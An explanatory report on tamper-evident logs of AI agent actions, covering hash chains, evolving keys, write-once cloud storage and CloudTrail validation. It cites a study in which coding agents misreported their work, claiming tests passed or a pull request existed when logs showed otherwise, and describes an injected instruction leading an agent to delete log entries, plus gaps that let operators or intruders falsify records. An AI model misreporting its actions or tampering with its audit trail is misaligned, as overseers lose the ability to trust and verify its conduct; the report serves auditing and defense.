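# Tamper-evident and verifiable logs of AI agent actions

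## What an agent's log is and who might falsify it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, query databases, operate a browser or call other companies' programming interfaces (APIs). Its log is the stored sequence of records describing those actions, with one record per action or event. Developers read the log to find the step at which a task failed. Auditors, customers and investigators read it when something has gone wrong and two parties disagree about what the agent did. The program code cannot settle such a dispute because the model chooses each action while the task is running.

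In most deployments, the organisation that runs the agent (the operator) also controls the machines it runs on. Software called the harness carries out the agent's tool calls and writes the log. Anyone who checks the log later (a verifier) must therefore trust the operator to record the agent's actions honestly and to keep anyone from altering the record afterwards. Tamper-evident logging reduces this dependence by letting a verifier detect changes to the log, though it does not prevent them.

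Demand for such logs comes from customers and regulators. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that vendors adopt it because it helps them get through customers' security reviews. He has an interest in promoting the package, since he hopes to sell a related service, and he says adoption is still early. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events from 2 December 2027. Standards bodies have not yet settled how to build the logs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked the public how agents could log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner".

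### One tool call from request to result

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. A paper supplier has billed the company for €12,400. The agent has read the invoice and obtained a manager's approval, and now has to send the money.

The model cannot do this itself. It only produces text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how that text becomes an action:

1. The harness sends the conversation so far, with a list of the available tools, to the model provider's servers.
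2. The model returns a structured request, which names a payment tool and gives its arguments: the amount and the account to be credited.
3. The harness extracts the arguments and calls the bank's API.
4. The bank makes the transfer and returns a confirmation number.
5. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either asks for another tool or gives its final answer.

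Several parties along this path could keep a record. The model provider receives every request and result, and can store copies. The bank keeps its own record of the transfer. If the operator has placed a gateway (a component that carries the agent's traffic) between the harness and the bank, the gateway can record steps 3 and 4. The operating system can record which programs ran and which network connections they opened. The harness takes part in all five steps and has the information linking each call to its task, so it is the convenient place to write the log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that most logging systems sit inside the agent's own software and that a smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary. Boundary systems can record actions that internal ones may miss, but they have to work out which agent and task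 each action belonged to.

Separate writers are not always independent of the operator. In Zhao's teaching case, a firm's agent sends emails, and records are kept in the agent's log, on a server that issues permissions, and at the mail gateway. The operator supplies the first record, and its own departments export the other two. By contrast, the operator cannot normally edit files held by a bank or a model provider.

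For some tools, the harness's record of an action is only a copy of what the provider reported. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and certain code executions on its own servers and sends the operator's software a description of what ran and what came back.

Logs differ in how much they record about each action. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an entry for one tool call that holds an identifier, a time, the session, the permission used and the policy decision that allowed the call. The entry holds short fingerprints of the arguments and outputs instead of their full content, or payload, so a verifier can read the payload only if it is stored elsewhere. Many logs never capture it. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for software traces, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes it optional to record message content, which includes the arguments of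 tool calls. The trace of a payment might therefore include token counts but not the amount paid. In the terms of *Auditable Agents* (2026), a log that notes a database call without the query or the returned data has *covered* the action, but nobody can *recover* what happened from it.

### Why the agent's own summary is not a log

An agent usually finishes a task with a message about what it did, and many users read only that message. The model generates it the same way it generates any other text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work these messages cover. From a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, they kept the 5,115 that had both a log and a usable final report. They used a language model to split each report into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one logged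 action, using rules for most cases and a model for the harder ones. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

Much of that is because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report of that size could cover at most about 7% of such a log. The figure is therefore not evidence of concealment. In a second test, a model saw only the report and tried to list the types of action behind it. Its score averaged 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented actions.

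Individual claims are a stronger reason to doubt the summary as evidence. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed only text searches over the test files and no test run. Another reported a new pull request (a proposed code change), but its log contained no command to create one. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cannot say how common false claims are, because the model that judged claims agreed with a human coder on only 55 of 99, and they draw no conclusion from its verdicts. All the sessions concern coding, so an invoice agent might report its actions more or less accurately.

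The comparison assumes the log is accurate because the harness records calls as they occur and the model does not write the entries. That assumption is reasonable for judging summaries, but it requires trusting the harness and whoever stores the file.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Nearly every technique for protecting a log uses one or more of three tools.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The common function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A verifier who has kept the 64 digits can recompute a file's hash years later and learn whether even one character has changed. But a hash does not hide an input that is easy to guess.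 Someone who knows that a hashed argument is a sum below a million euros can try every sum until one matches, so careful designers add a secret random value to the input before hashing it.

A *public-key signature* uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. The signer computes the signature from the private key and a record, or more often the record's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches exactly those bytes, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed this content at some point. The content may still be incorrect, and the holder can later sign a different version.

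In its simplest form, a *timestamp* is a clock reading that the harness copies into the record. Anyone who controls the machine can set that clock. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that the times in the transcripts followed the machine's own clock. A stronger kind of timestamp comes from an outside party, which receives the hash of a record, adds the time and signs both. This proves that the record existed by the stated time, but not when it was created or whether the event it describes happened.

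### Eight ways to falsify eight records

The payment to the paper supplier was the sixth of eight tool calls, and the harness numbered its records from zero.

| Record | Tool call |
|---|---|
| r0 | Search the company mailbox for unpaid invoices |
| r1 | Open the supplier's invoice for €12,400 |
| r2 | Look up the supplier's bank account in the company database |
| r3 | Compare the invoice with the purchase order |
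| r4 | Ask the finance manager for approval, and receive it |
| r5 | Pay €12,400 to the supplier's account |
| r6 | Mark the invoice as paid in the accounts |
| r7 | Email a payment notice to the supplier |

Apart from the model provider, only the bank (r5) and the supplier (r7) stand outside the company and see anything of this run. Someone who wants the log to mislead has the following options:

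- *Edit*: change the amount or the account number in r5.
- *Deletion*: remove r5 from the middle, so that an approval is followed directly by a bookkeeping entry.
- *Truncation*: cut off r5, r6 and r7. The log now looks like that of a run which stopped after the approval. Truncation is a form of deletion, but a harder one to detect, because no later record survives to betray the gap.
- *Reordering*: place the approval before the payment when in fact the manager approved it afterwards.
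- *Insertion*: add an approval that nobody gave.
- *Equivocation*: keep two versions of the log, and show one to the auditor and the other to the supplier. Each version may be flawless on its own.
- *Omission at the time of writing*: let the harness make the payment and write no r5.
- *False content at the time of writing*: let the harness pay one account and record another in r5.

The timing of a falsification matters more than its type. Edits, deletions, truncation, reordering and insertion change an existing log, so an earlier fingerprint of the log can expose them. Verifiers can detect equivocation only by comparing what they received. Omission and false content leave no earlier, correct version to compare the log with.

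### Who might do it

An outside intruder who takes over the agent has an obvious motive to tamper with its log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the risk that such an attacker erases the evidence of the break-in, and recommends append-only storage and hash-linked records against it. The intruder can't change or erase records that were moved to another system before the break-in, unless he breaks into that system too.

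An insider, such as an administrator who diverted the payment, has legitimate access to the storage and perhaps to the signing key. Dividing this access among several employees helps against an insider but not against the operator as a whole, which owns the machines, holds the keys, chooses the harness and decides what a verifier receives. The operator can carry out all eight attacks. Help Net Security gives the example of an operator that deletes the records of an embarrassing day and recomputes the fingerprints, which makes the file consistent again. The operator is the adversary that matters to a customer or a court, and a protection run entirely by the operator cannot rule out that the operator falsified the log.

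A fault in the harness can make the log false without anyone intending it. If the harness crashes after the bank replies but before it writes the reply to disk, the log omits r5, just as it would if someone had left it out deliberately. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. An error in the harness can therefore affect all the evidence.

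The agent itself can be the adversary when its tools can reach the log. Li and colleagues point out that the audited process writes the transcript into files its own tools can modify. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file with less protection than operating systems give theirs, and that malicious add-ons can overwrite it. An agent can tamper with its log without any intent to deceive, since an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead it to run a command that deletes a log entry. Moving the log out of the agent's reach removes this problem, but the operator can still alter the file.

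### Unaltered, complete, true

"Can this log be trusted?" contains three questions, and the evidence that answers one may be worthless for the others.

The log has integrity if r0 to r7 are the same records, in the same order, as when the harness wrote them. Hashes and signatures work well for checking this, provided that at least one fingerprint is stored where the suspected adversary cannot replace it.

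A log is *complete* if every action in scope has a record. Suppose the agent also made a ninth call, a second payment, that the harness never logged. The eight records would still be intact. As Zhao puts it, no field reveals an event that nobody wrote down, so the verifier needs to compare the log with another party's record of the same actions, such as the bank's statement.

*Is the log true?* If r5 names the supplier's account but the money went elsewhere, r5 is false even though it exists and nobody has altered it. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records and protected them with linked hashes, and the hashes verified every time. Financial auditors have long separated the last two questions. Their standard ISA 315, which Zhao adapts to agents, distinguishes *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) from *completeness* (every event has a record).

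How much of this a verifier needs depends on the claim. To support the claim that the agent paid only invoices a manager had approved, the verifier must account for every payment in the period. A single authenticated payment without approval is enough to refute it, even if half the agent's log is missing. Zhao adds that this refutation holds only if the record of approvals is complete, because the violation is the absence of an approval. In the teaching case with the emails, one message carried a confirmation from the agent's chat window but had no matching grant on the permission server, so the verdict against the firm holds only if nothing is missing from the server's log.

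## Hash chains that link each record to the last

A hash chain gives each record a hash that also depends on every record before it. When the harness writes record number i, it computes

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes end to end. The first record has no previous hash, so the harness uses a fixed value, such as 32 zero bytes. In the invoice run, h5 depends on the payment record r5 and on h4, which depends on the manager's approval r4 and on h3, and so on back to r0. The harness stores each hash beside its record. Some formats instead put each hash inside the next record, which links the records in the same way. A hash chain can also link batches of records, as Amazon does with the digest files of its CloudTrail logging service.

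### Editing r5

Suppose an administrator changes the account number in r5. A verifier recomputes the chain from r0, using each hash to compute the next, and compares each one with the stored hash. Whether the verifier detects the change depends on whether the administrator also replaced the stored hashes.

| Comparison | Stored hashes left alone | Stored hashes recomputed from r5 onward |
|---|---|---|
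| h0 to h4 | match | match |
| h5 | mismatch | match |
| h6 | mismatch | match |
| h7 | mismatch | match |
| h7 against a copy the auditor received earlier | mismatch | mismatch |

In the careless case, the verifier can also locate the edit by checking r6 against the stored h5 instead of the recomputed one, because then only the comparison at r5 fails. Deleting, inserting or swapping records inside the log causes similar failures. If r5 is deleted, for example, the verifier computes H(h4 ‖ r6), which does not match the stored h6.

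A careful administrator can avoid all of this by recomputing the hashes, because the formula is public and uses no secret. Three new hashes make the altered log consistent again. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for agents, reports that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so an adversary could rebuild a chain of 10,000 records in roughly a second.

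As the last row of the table shows, an auditor who received h7 before the edit can detect it, because the recomputed chain ends in a different value. A copy of h5 or h6 would also reveal the edit, but a copy of h4 would not, because the edit doesn't change h4. A hash held outside the operator's control protects only the records up to its own position. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, accepts this limit for the audit chain of an authorisation gateway, where a privileged user can rewrite the whole database undetected unless someone has stored the latest hash externally.

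### The end of the log

Each record except the last has a successor whose hash depends on it, so an intruder who wants to change the last record, r7, only has to recompute h7. If he instead truncates the log by deleting r5, r6 and r7 with their hashes, he has nothing to recompute, because the remaining log is exactly the log that existed after the fifth call. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted records at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. A plain chain exposed the change at every position except the final record.

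This weakness helps intruders because the records of a break-in are the newest in the log, and for a while no later records link back to them. A closing record that gives the total number of records can help, but a crashed run also lacks one, so a missing closing record is only weak evidence of tampering.

### Keys that change after every record

Alternatively, the harness can use a secret key to compute a short tag for each record, called a message authentication code (MAC). Only someone with the same key can produce or check the tag. With an ordinary MAC, an intruder who takes over the machine and finds the key can forge tags.

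*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses this by changing the key after every record. The logging machine and a trusted verifier start with a shared secret, A0. The machine uses A0 to compute a tag for r0, derives the next key as A1 = H(A0), and erases A0. It then uses A1 for r1, derives A2, erases A1, and so on. The verifier keeps A0 and can derive all the later keys. An intruder who arrives just after r4 finds A5 and can compute A6 and A7 from it, but cannot reverse the hash function to obtain A4, and so cannot give an altered r4 a valid tag.

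Cryptographers call this property forward security. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2003) uses a game to define it. The adversary may ask for valid tags on messages of his choice, then chooses when to break in and receives the key in use at that moment. The scheme is forward-secure if he has only a negligible chance of producing a tag on a new message that is valid for an earlier period.

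Schneier and Kelsey also point out that a logger can protect the records it wrote before a compromise but cannot guarantee the truth of those written afterwards. An intruder who holds A5 can invent r5, r6 and r7 and give each a valid tag, because he can compute the tags just as the honest software would have. Later designs have kept this limit, and Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt it for agents.

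Evolving keys protect a log from an intruder, or from an agent that gains access to the log partway through a run, but they don't protect a customer from the operator. The operator's machine held A0 at the start, and the operator could have copied it before the software erased it. With that copy, the operator can rewrite the entire log and produce valid tags throughout. This is true even if the auditor generates A0, because the machine still needs it to begin.

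### Truncation and aggregate tags

Evolving keys do not prevent truncation if each record has a separate tag. An intruder who arrives after r7 can delete r5 to r7 with their tags, and r0 to r4 will still verify. The intruder cannot forge a replacement r5 because the machine has erased A5.

*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2009) describes this attack and proposes aggregate authentication as a defense. The machine merges the tags of all records into one value and discards the separate tags. Some versions of the scheme use MACs, and others use public-key signatures, which anyone can check.

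A simple way to merge tags is XOR, an operation on bits that undoes itself when applied twice. If t0 to t7 are the eight tags, the aggregate is

T = t0 ⊕ t1 ⊕ … ⊕ t7

To pass off r0 to r4 as the full log, the intruder needs the aggregate of t0 to t4. He could remove t5, t6 and t7 from T by XORing them in again, but computing those tags requires keys that no longer exist. XOR ignores order, but he still can't reorder the records undetected because each position has its own key.

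If a disk error damages one byte of r2, the aggregate check fails for all eight records, and the verifier cannot identify which one changed.

### NITRO, a fast logger inside the Linux kernel

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes NITRO, a logger that addresses this drawback by periodically saving the aggregate. Saving these intermediate values in readable form would make truncation possible again, because an intruder could cut the log at a saved value and present that value as the current one. Zhao and colleagues show that, under their definition of security, an adversary can always successfully truncate the log of KennyLoggings, an earlier logger that stores a readable tag for every record.

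NITRO encrypts the saved values. From a secret state S and a keyed function F whose outputs look random, it derives three values:

- F_S(0), the next state
- F_S(1), the key for the next record
- F_S(2), a mask that it XORs with the aggregate before saving it

It then overwrites the old state and key. The auditor knows the initial secrets and can recompute every mask. If the value saved after r3 matches but the final aggregate does not, the auditor knows that r0 to r3 are intact.

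The accompanying security definition is stricter than one that counts only forged messages, because it also treats a shortened log as a forgery. The adversary chooses all the records and then receives the current key and state, the final aggregate and every encrypted value. He wins if the auditor accepts a log in which any of those records is altered or missing. Zhao and colleagues prove that to win he would have to break the underlying keyed functions or guess the tag, which is 64 bits long in their implementation.

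NITRO runs on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators load small, automatically checked programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, without rebuilding it. NITRO records 68 kinds of system call, which are requests a program makes to the kernel, such as to open a file or a network connection. It computes the tag as soon as the call occurs. Several earlier loggers queued records first, and an attacker who gained full control quickly enough could change them in the queue. NITRO also gives each processor core its own key and aggregate, so that cores do not wait for one another. The secrets for 36 cores take about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings.

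Speed matters because an overloaded logger loses records. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests, each 30 times, on virtual machines with 36 logical cores. QuickLog2, the fastest earlier logger with comparable protection, lost between 31% and 98% of its records, while NITRO lost between 0% and 2.2%. eAudit, which has no cryptographic protection, lost up to 4.9%. When they added NITRO's cryptography to eAudit without redesigning it, eAudit lost between 10% and 52%. They also report that NITRO performs 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress, and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary applications such as web servers.

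Even a 2% loss is a problem for someone who needs a complete log, and it may also cause false alarms. NITRO adds each record to the aggregate before buffering it, so if the buffer later drops a record, the auditor's check should fail just as it would if someone had deleted the record. A variant called NITRO-R deliberately removes repeated events before computing tags, and Zhao and colleagues advise financial platforms to use the ordinary version.

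In simulations of two known attacks, repeated 20 times, NITRO detected every alteration and identified the unmodified records. But an intruder with full control can still delete everything on the disk. Zhao and colleagues accept that recovering intact records is mainly useful when the logger also writes to storage that nobody can overwrite. They built NITRO for servers, and its records describe system calls, so the payment in r5 would probably appear as a network connection to the bank, without the amount.

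### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's proposal describes the agent's actions themselves. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Sharif, who works for the firm CyberSecAI, submitted the proposal as an individual in March 2026 and revised it on 19 August.

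Each record is in JSON, a common text format, and has twelve mandatory fields. Nine of them identify the record, the session, the agent and its software version, and give the time, the action's type, details and outcome, and a trust level for the agent's identity. The field *prev_hash* contains the SHA-256 hash of the complete previous record, and another field repeats that record's identifier. The twelfth field, added in August, states whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Signatures are optional.

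The new field comes with a rule for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Before such a system moves money, it must record the decision to allow the payment, and afterwards it must add a second record with the outcome. If the harness crashed while the bank was processing the €12,400, the log would still contain the first record. Sharif requires this because a record written after the action cannot prove that any policy check came first. But the writer of the log fills in the field, so an operator can write both records after the payment and label one as earlier, and the chain will still verify.

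A session should end with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash computed from all the *prev_hash* values. Sharif recommends storing this session hash in a separate append-only system, which would provide the outside copy that a chain needs. However, he does not require the closing record, and he recommends that monitoring software add a synthetic one when an agent crashes. An operator could therefore delete r5 to r7, add a synthetic closing record, and claim that the agent crashed after the approval.

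The draft's first version estimated the time and storage each record needs. Sharif puts the time at about 2 milliseconds on unspecified "commodity hardware", nearly all of it for the signature. His example of a payment call takes 890 milliseconds, so logging would add little delay. A record with only the original mandatory fields takes up 500 to 800 bytes.

### Why a record must always produce the same bytes

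A verifier can reproduce a record's hash only from exactly the same bytes. Databases and other programs often rewrite JSON without changing its meaning, for example by swapping two fields, adding spaces, or turning 12400 into 12400.0. Each version has a different hash, so a harmless rewrite could look like tampering. Log designers prevent this by hashing a canonical form, in which a given record always has the same byte sequence.

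Sharif allows only the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts field names, removes optional spaces and writes numbers as JavaScript does, so 12400 and 12400.0 both become 12400. JavaScript can't represent every whole number above 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) exactly, so two transaction numbers above that limit that differ only in the last digit can become identical bytes. A verifier would then miss a change from one to the other. Designers can avoid this by storing long identifiers as text.

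Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a binary format defined in RFC 8949. It sorts field names, uses the shortest encoding of each number, and represents whole numbers of up to 64 bits exactly. But it treats 12400 and 12400.0 as different kinds of number, so everyone who writes records has to agree on which to use.

RFC 8785 already fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers in JSON, and neither it nor deterministic CBOR merges variant forms of Unicode characters. For example, a computer can store the "é" in a supplier's name as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen but have different hashes under both standards. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they claim that deterministic CBOR removes JSON's problems with field order, decimal numbers and variant characters.

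### Putting concurrent calls in order

Agents can make several tool calls at once. The invoice agent might look up the supplier's account (r2) while it compares the invoice with the purchase order (r3). If two parts of the harness each linked a record to r1, the chain would split in two.

Bindschaedler and colleagues route all records through a single writer, which adds them one at a time and numbers them. Calls that ran in parallel also share a group label. Without it, a verifier might conclude that one call used another's result merely because it was recorded later. The chain proves the order in which the writer added the records, but if an approval and a payment belong to the same group, their positions do not establish that the approval came first.

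Sharif forbids branches within a session and gives each parallel path its own session and chain. The parent session must record the new session's identifier but need not record any of its hashes. Someone could therefore rewrite the entire parallel session without changing the parent's chain. Adding the session hash to the parent's chain when the parallel work ends would make such a rewrite detectable.

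NITRO keeps a separate sequence for each processor core, and investigators use timestamps and core numbers to reconstruct the order of events. This is the fastest of the three arrangements, but the order across cores then depends on the machine's clock.

### Erasing a payload without breaking the chain

The payment notice in r7 contains the email address of someone at the supplier, who may have a legal right to have it erased under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If r7 contains the address itself, deleting it changes the record and the chain no longer verifies. The harness can avoid this by putting a salted commitment in the record instead of the payload:

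1. It generates a random value s7 of 256 bits, called a salt.
2. It computes c7 = H(s7 ‖ p7), where p7 is the payload, and writes c7 into r7.
3. It stores p7 and s7 outside the chain.

A verifier checks the payload by obtaining p7 and s7 and recomputing c7. The operator can erase the payload by deleting every copy of p7 and s7. The record r7 still contains c7, so its bytes and all the hashes stay the same.

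Without the salt, someone could find the value behind c7 by hashing guesses, as with any hash of a predictable value. At the 0.01 milliseconds per hash that Sharif gives for SHA-256, testing ten million email addresses would take 100 seconds. A secret 256-bit salt makes this infeasible because the guesser would have to guess the salt as well.

Sharif's format uses unsalted hashes for inputs, outputs and tool arguments. The August version adds an optional fingerprint of an action's full content, and Sharif writes that this hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". That is true only if the content is too unpredictable to guess. He also tells operators to treat hashed personal data as personal data, yet recommends keeping the fingerprint after erasure.

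His procedure for erasure also weakens the chain. The operator replaces the record with a *tombstone*, which contains the reason for the deletion and the hash of the original record. The next record's *prev_hash* does not match the tombstone's own hash, so the verifier compares it with the original hash stored in the tombstone. The chain therefore does not protect the rest of the tombstone. An operator could replace the payment record r5 with a tombstone that cites the GDPR, and the log would still pass verification. The tombstone keeps the original record's signature, but nobody can check it once the signed content is gone. Salted commitments need no such exception because the record never changes.

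Deleting every copy of a payload can be difficult when backups exist. An operator can instead encrypt each payload and destroy the key, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. Kodathala's aiAuthZ clears the encrypted payloads themselves and keeps the rows of the chain. The way a system derives its keys determines whether destroying one is enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each record's key from a batch key, and they point out that deleting the record's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. The same applies to deleting a batch key, because their system derives all batch keys from a single master secret. Using an independent random key for each payload avoids the problem but requires storing one key per record.

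Destroying the encryption key leaves any plain hash of the payload in the record. This method therefore also needs salted commitments, and the operator has to destroy the salt along with the key. Afterwards, a verifier can confirm that the agent sent an email at that point in the run, but not to whom. The verifier also cannot tell from the chain whether the operator erased the payload to comply with the law or to remove evidence.

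## Write-once storage and cloud log-integrity features

A hash chain needs an outside copy of at least one hash, and large cloud providers sell storage suited to holding that copy. Once the customer writes a file, nobody using the customer's account can change or delete it before a preset date. The industry built this "write once, read many" (WORM) storage largely for financial firms, whose regulators prescribe how they keep records.

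An operator can keep the whole log in write-once storage instead of only a hash. If someone then changes the payment record r5, a verifier can see its original contents as well as detect the change.

### Who can shorten a lock or delete a file

S3, the cloud storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), stores files in containers called buckets. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for locking these files. In *governance* mode, a user with a special permission can still shorten the lock or delete the file. The request must include a header to override the lock, but AWS's web console adds it by default, so an administrator with the permission may not notice any obstacle. In *compliance* mode, no user can shorten the lock or delete the locked file, including the root user, who has full control of the account.

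Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud each offer a retention policy that customers can change until they lock it. Microsoft intends the unlocked state for testing and recommends locking the policy within about 24 hours. Google warns that locking a policy with its Bucket Lock feature is irreversible.

| | S3 compliance mode | Azure, locked policy | Google Cloud, locked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the period | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
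| Extend the period | Users with permission | Yes, up to five times for a policy on a whole container | Yes |
| Delete a file early | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Remaining way out | Delete the AWS account | Stop paying, subject to the contract | Remove a block on the project, then delete the project |
| Weaker setting | Governance mode | Unlocked policy | Unlocked policy |

The fourth row matters most when the operator is the suspect. AWS states that deleting the account is the only way to remove a file in compliance mode before its retention period ends. A company that runs everything in one account would lose all of it, but a company that keeps its logs in a separate account, a sensible precaution against intruders, would lose little else. Google automatically places a lien on any project that contains a locked bucket, which blocks the project's deletion, but a project owner has permission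 to remove the lien. On Azure, a storage account can't be deleted while it contains a container with a locked policy, according to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. If the customer stops paying, however, Microsoft applies the ordinary data-retention terms of its contract despite the lock.

AWS and Microsoft also offer *legal holds*, which have no end date and so suit investigations of unknown length. On S3, anyone with the relevant permission can place or remove a hold. A hold alone therefore protects a log from employees who lack that permission, but not from the operator.

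### Which falsifications a lock prevents

Suppose the harness uploads all eight records of the invoice run to a bucket in compliance mode as soon as the run ends. From then on, nobody can edit, delete, truncate or reorder the stored records while the account exists, not even an administrator with every permission in the company. The lock prevents these changes instead of only exposing them.

An intruder can change a record on the local machine before the harness uploads it, so the harness should upload each record immediately after writing it.

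A lock does not stop the operator from omitting r5, falsifying it before upload, or keeping two locked buckets with different versions of the run. The operator can also add a file with an invented approval, because a locked bucket accepts new files. A hash chain or the provider's record of the upload time may expose the addition.

The verifier also has to trust the provider, whose software enforces the lock and whose staff maintain it. Microsoft's promise that nobody can delete locked data refers to users, including account administrators. AWS and Microsoft both cite assessments by Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, of whether their storage meets US rules for financial records. A cloud provider usually has no stake in a dispute about a €12,400 payment, so many verifiers would accept its word over the operator's. They still need to confirm the lock settings through the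 provider's interface, because an operator could alter a screenshot.

### Mistakes that leave a locked log exposed

S3 locks a particular version of a file, but the file's name stays open to new versions. If someone uploads an altered log under the same name, S3 accepts it as the current version and keeps the locked original as an older one. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because S3 adds a marker that hides the file. A verifier who downloads the log by name would get the altered version or nothing, and needs to list all the versions to find the original.

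The uploader may also be able to choose a short lock. On S3, retention settings on an individual upload override the bucket's default. A compromised harness with permission to set retention could store r5 with a one-day lock and delete it after the lock expires. The administrator can prevent this by withholding the permission or setting a minimum period in the bucket's policy.

Many harnesses append records to a single growing file. Azure rejects appends while a retention policy is active, unless a setting that allows protected appends is turned on. Without that setting, the harness must write each batch to a new file, and records are unprotected until they are uploaded.

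Locks also conflict with the duty to erase personal data. If r7 contains the supplier's email address, nobody can delete the address from a compliance-mode bucket before the lock expires. Salted commitments also help here, because the operator can lock the records and keep the payloads in ordinary storage, where they can be deleted. Encrypting the locked data and later destroying the key is less dependable. Google refuses to destroy keys in its own key service while they protect unexpired files in a locked bucket. An operator can avoid this restriction by encrypting the files with its own key before upload, but it could then make an inconvenient log unreadable by destroying that key, even while the lock is in force.

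### What a million records cost to store

Sharif gives a size of 500 to 800 bytes per record for his format, so a million records take up 0.5 to 0.8 gigabytes, excluding payloads. Microsoft charges no more for locked capacity than for ordinary capacity, so locking the records doesn't raise the price of storing them for a year.

Request charges depend on how the harness groups its records. Azure charges for one write each time a policy is set on a file version. For a million records, storing and locking each one separately would incur charges for a million uploads and a million policy requests. Putting a thousand records in each file would reduce both numbers to a thousand. Setting a policy on the whole container avoids the separate policy requests. Larger batches cost less but leave more records on the operator's machine if an intruder breaks in.

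### How CloudTrail signs its logs

AWS also keeps its own log, CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services in a customer's account, such as a request to create a server or change a permission. AWS writes these records, so they don't depend on the customer's harness, but it delivers them to a bucket that the customer controls. An optional feature, log file validation, lets a verifier detect later changes to the log files. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the console turns this feature on by default for new trails (CloudTrail's logging configurations), but command-line users have to request it.

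It works as follows:

1. CloudTrail delivers log files to the bucket and computes a SHA-256 hash of each.
2. Every hour it creates a *digest file* that lists the log files delivered in that hour with their hashes. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows the other contents, which include the start and end of the hour, the times of the oldest and newest events, and the location, hash and signature of the previous digest.
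3. It signs the digest with a private key that AWS holds. Each Region, AWS's term for a geographic group of data centres, has different keys.
4. It stores the digest in the same bucket as the logs, in a separate folder, and attaches the signature to the file's metadata.

AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the exact input to the signature. If D_n is the digest for hour n, t_n the end of that hour and p_n the digest's storage location, the signature is

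σ_n = Sign(H(t_n ‖ p_n ‖ H(D_n) ‖ σ_{n−1}))

with line breaks between the four parts. Because each signature covers the one before it, the digests form a hash chain with one link per hour. An administrator cannot rebuild this chain after an edit, because he would need AWS's private key to sign the new digests.

A verifier can run the *validate-logs* command, which works backwards from the newest digest in the chosen period. According to AWS, the command checks that the digest is in its recorded location, verifies its signature with a public key obtained from AWS, compares the hash of each listed log file, and moves on to the previous digest. The command needs a connection to AWS and read access to the original bucket, so an outside auditor depends on the operator to grant that access.

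The summary in AWS's sample output could be misread. It reports that 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files are valid, but nobody can check the log files listed in the invalid digest, and the sample shows no results for them. The command also ignores files that no digest lists, so a forged log file placed in the bucket produces no error. To check whether CloudTrail delivered a particular file, the verifier has to run the command in detailed mode and look for the file in the output.

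### Quiet hours and gaps

If nothing happens in the account for an hour, CloudTrail still delivers a signed digest with an empty list of log files. This helps detect truncation, which a plain hash chain cannot reveal. If an administrator deletes every log file and digest after 14:00, the remaining chain still verifies, but the verifier checks for a digest for each hour and finds none after that time.

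An empty CloudTrail digest doesn't prove that an hour had no events, because the digest covers the log files *delivered* in that hour, and delivery can lag behind the events. When processing delays keep log files out of the original digest, CloudTrail lists them later in "backfill" digests, which form a second chain. To establish that no events occurred, a verifier therefore also has to check the later digests and the backfill chain.

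An operator can also switch validation off. CloudTrail never creates digests for log files delivered while it is off. When validation is switched back on, a new chain starts with empty fields where the link to the previous digest would be. The verifier can detect the gap but cannot check the files within it. A faulty bucket policy or a service disruption can also leave digests missing, but CloudTrail tries to redeliver them once the problem is fixed, so a broken chain may be temporary.

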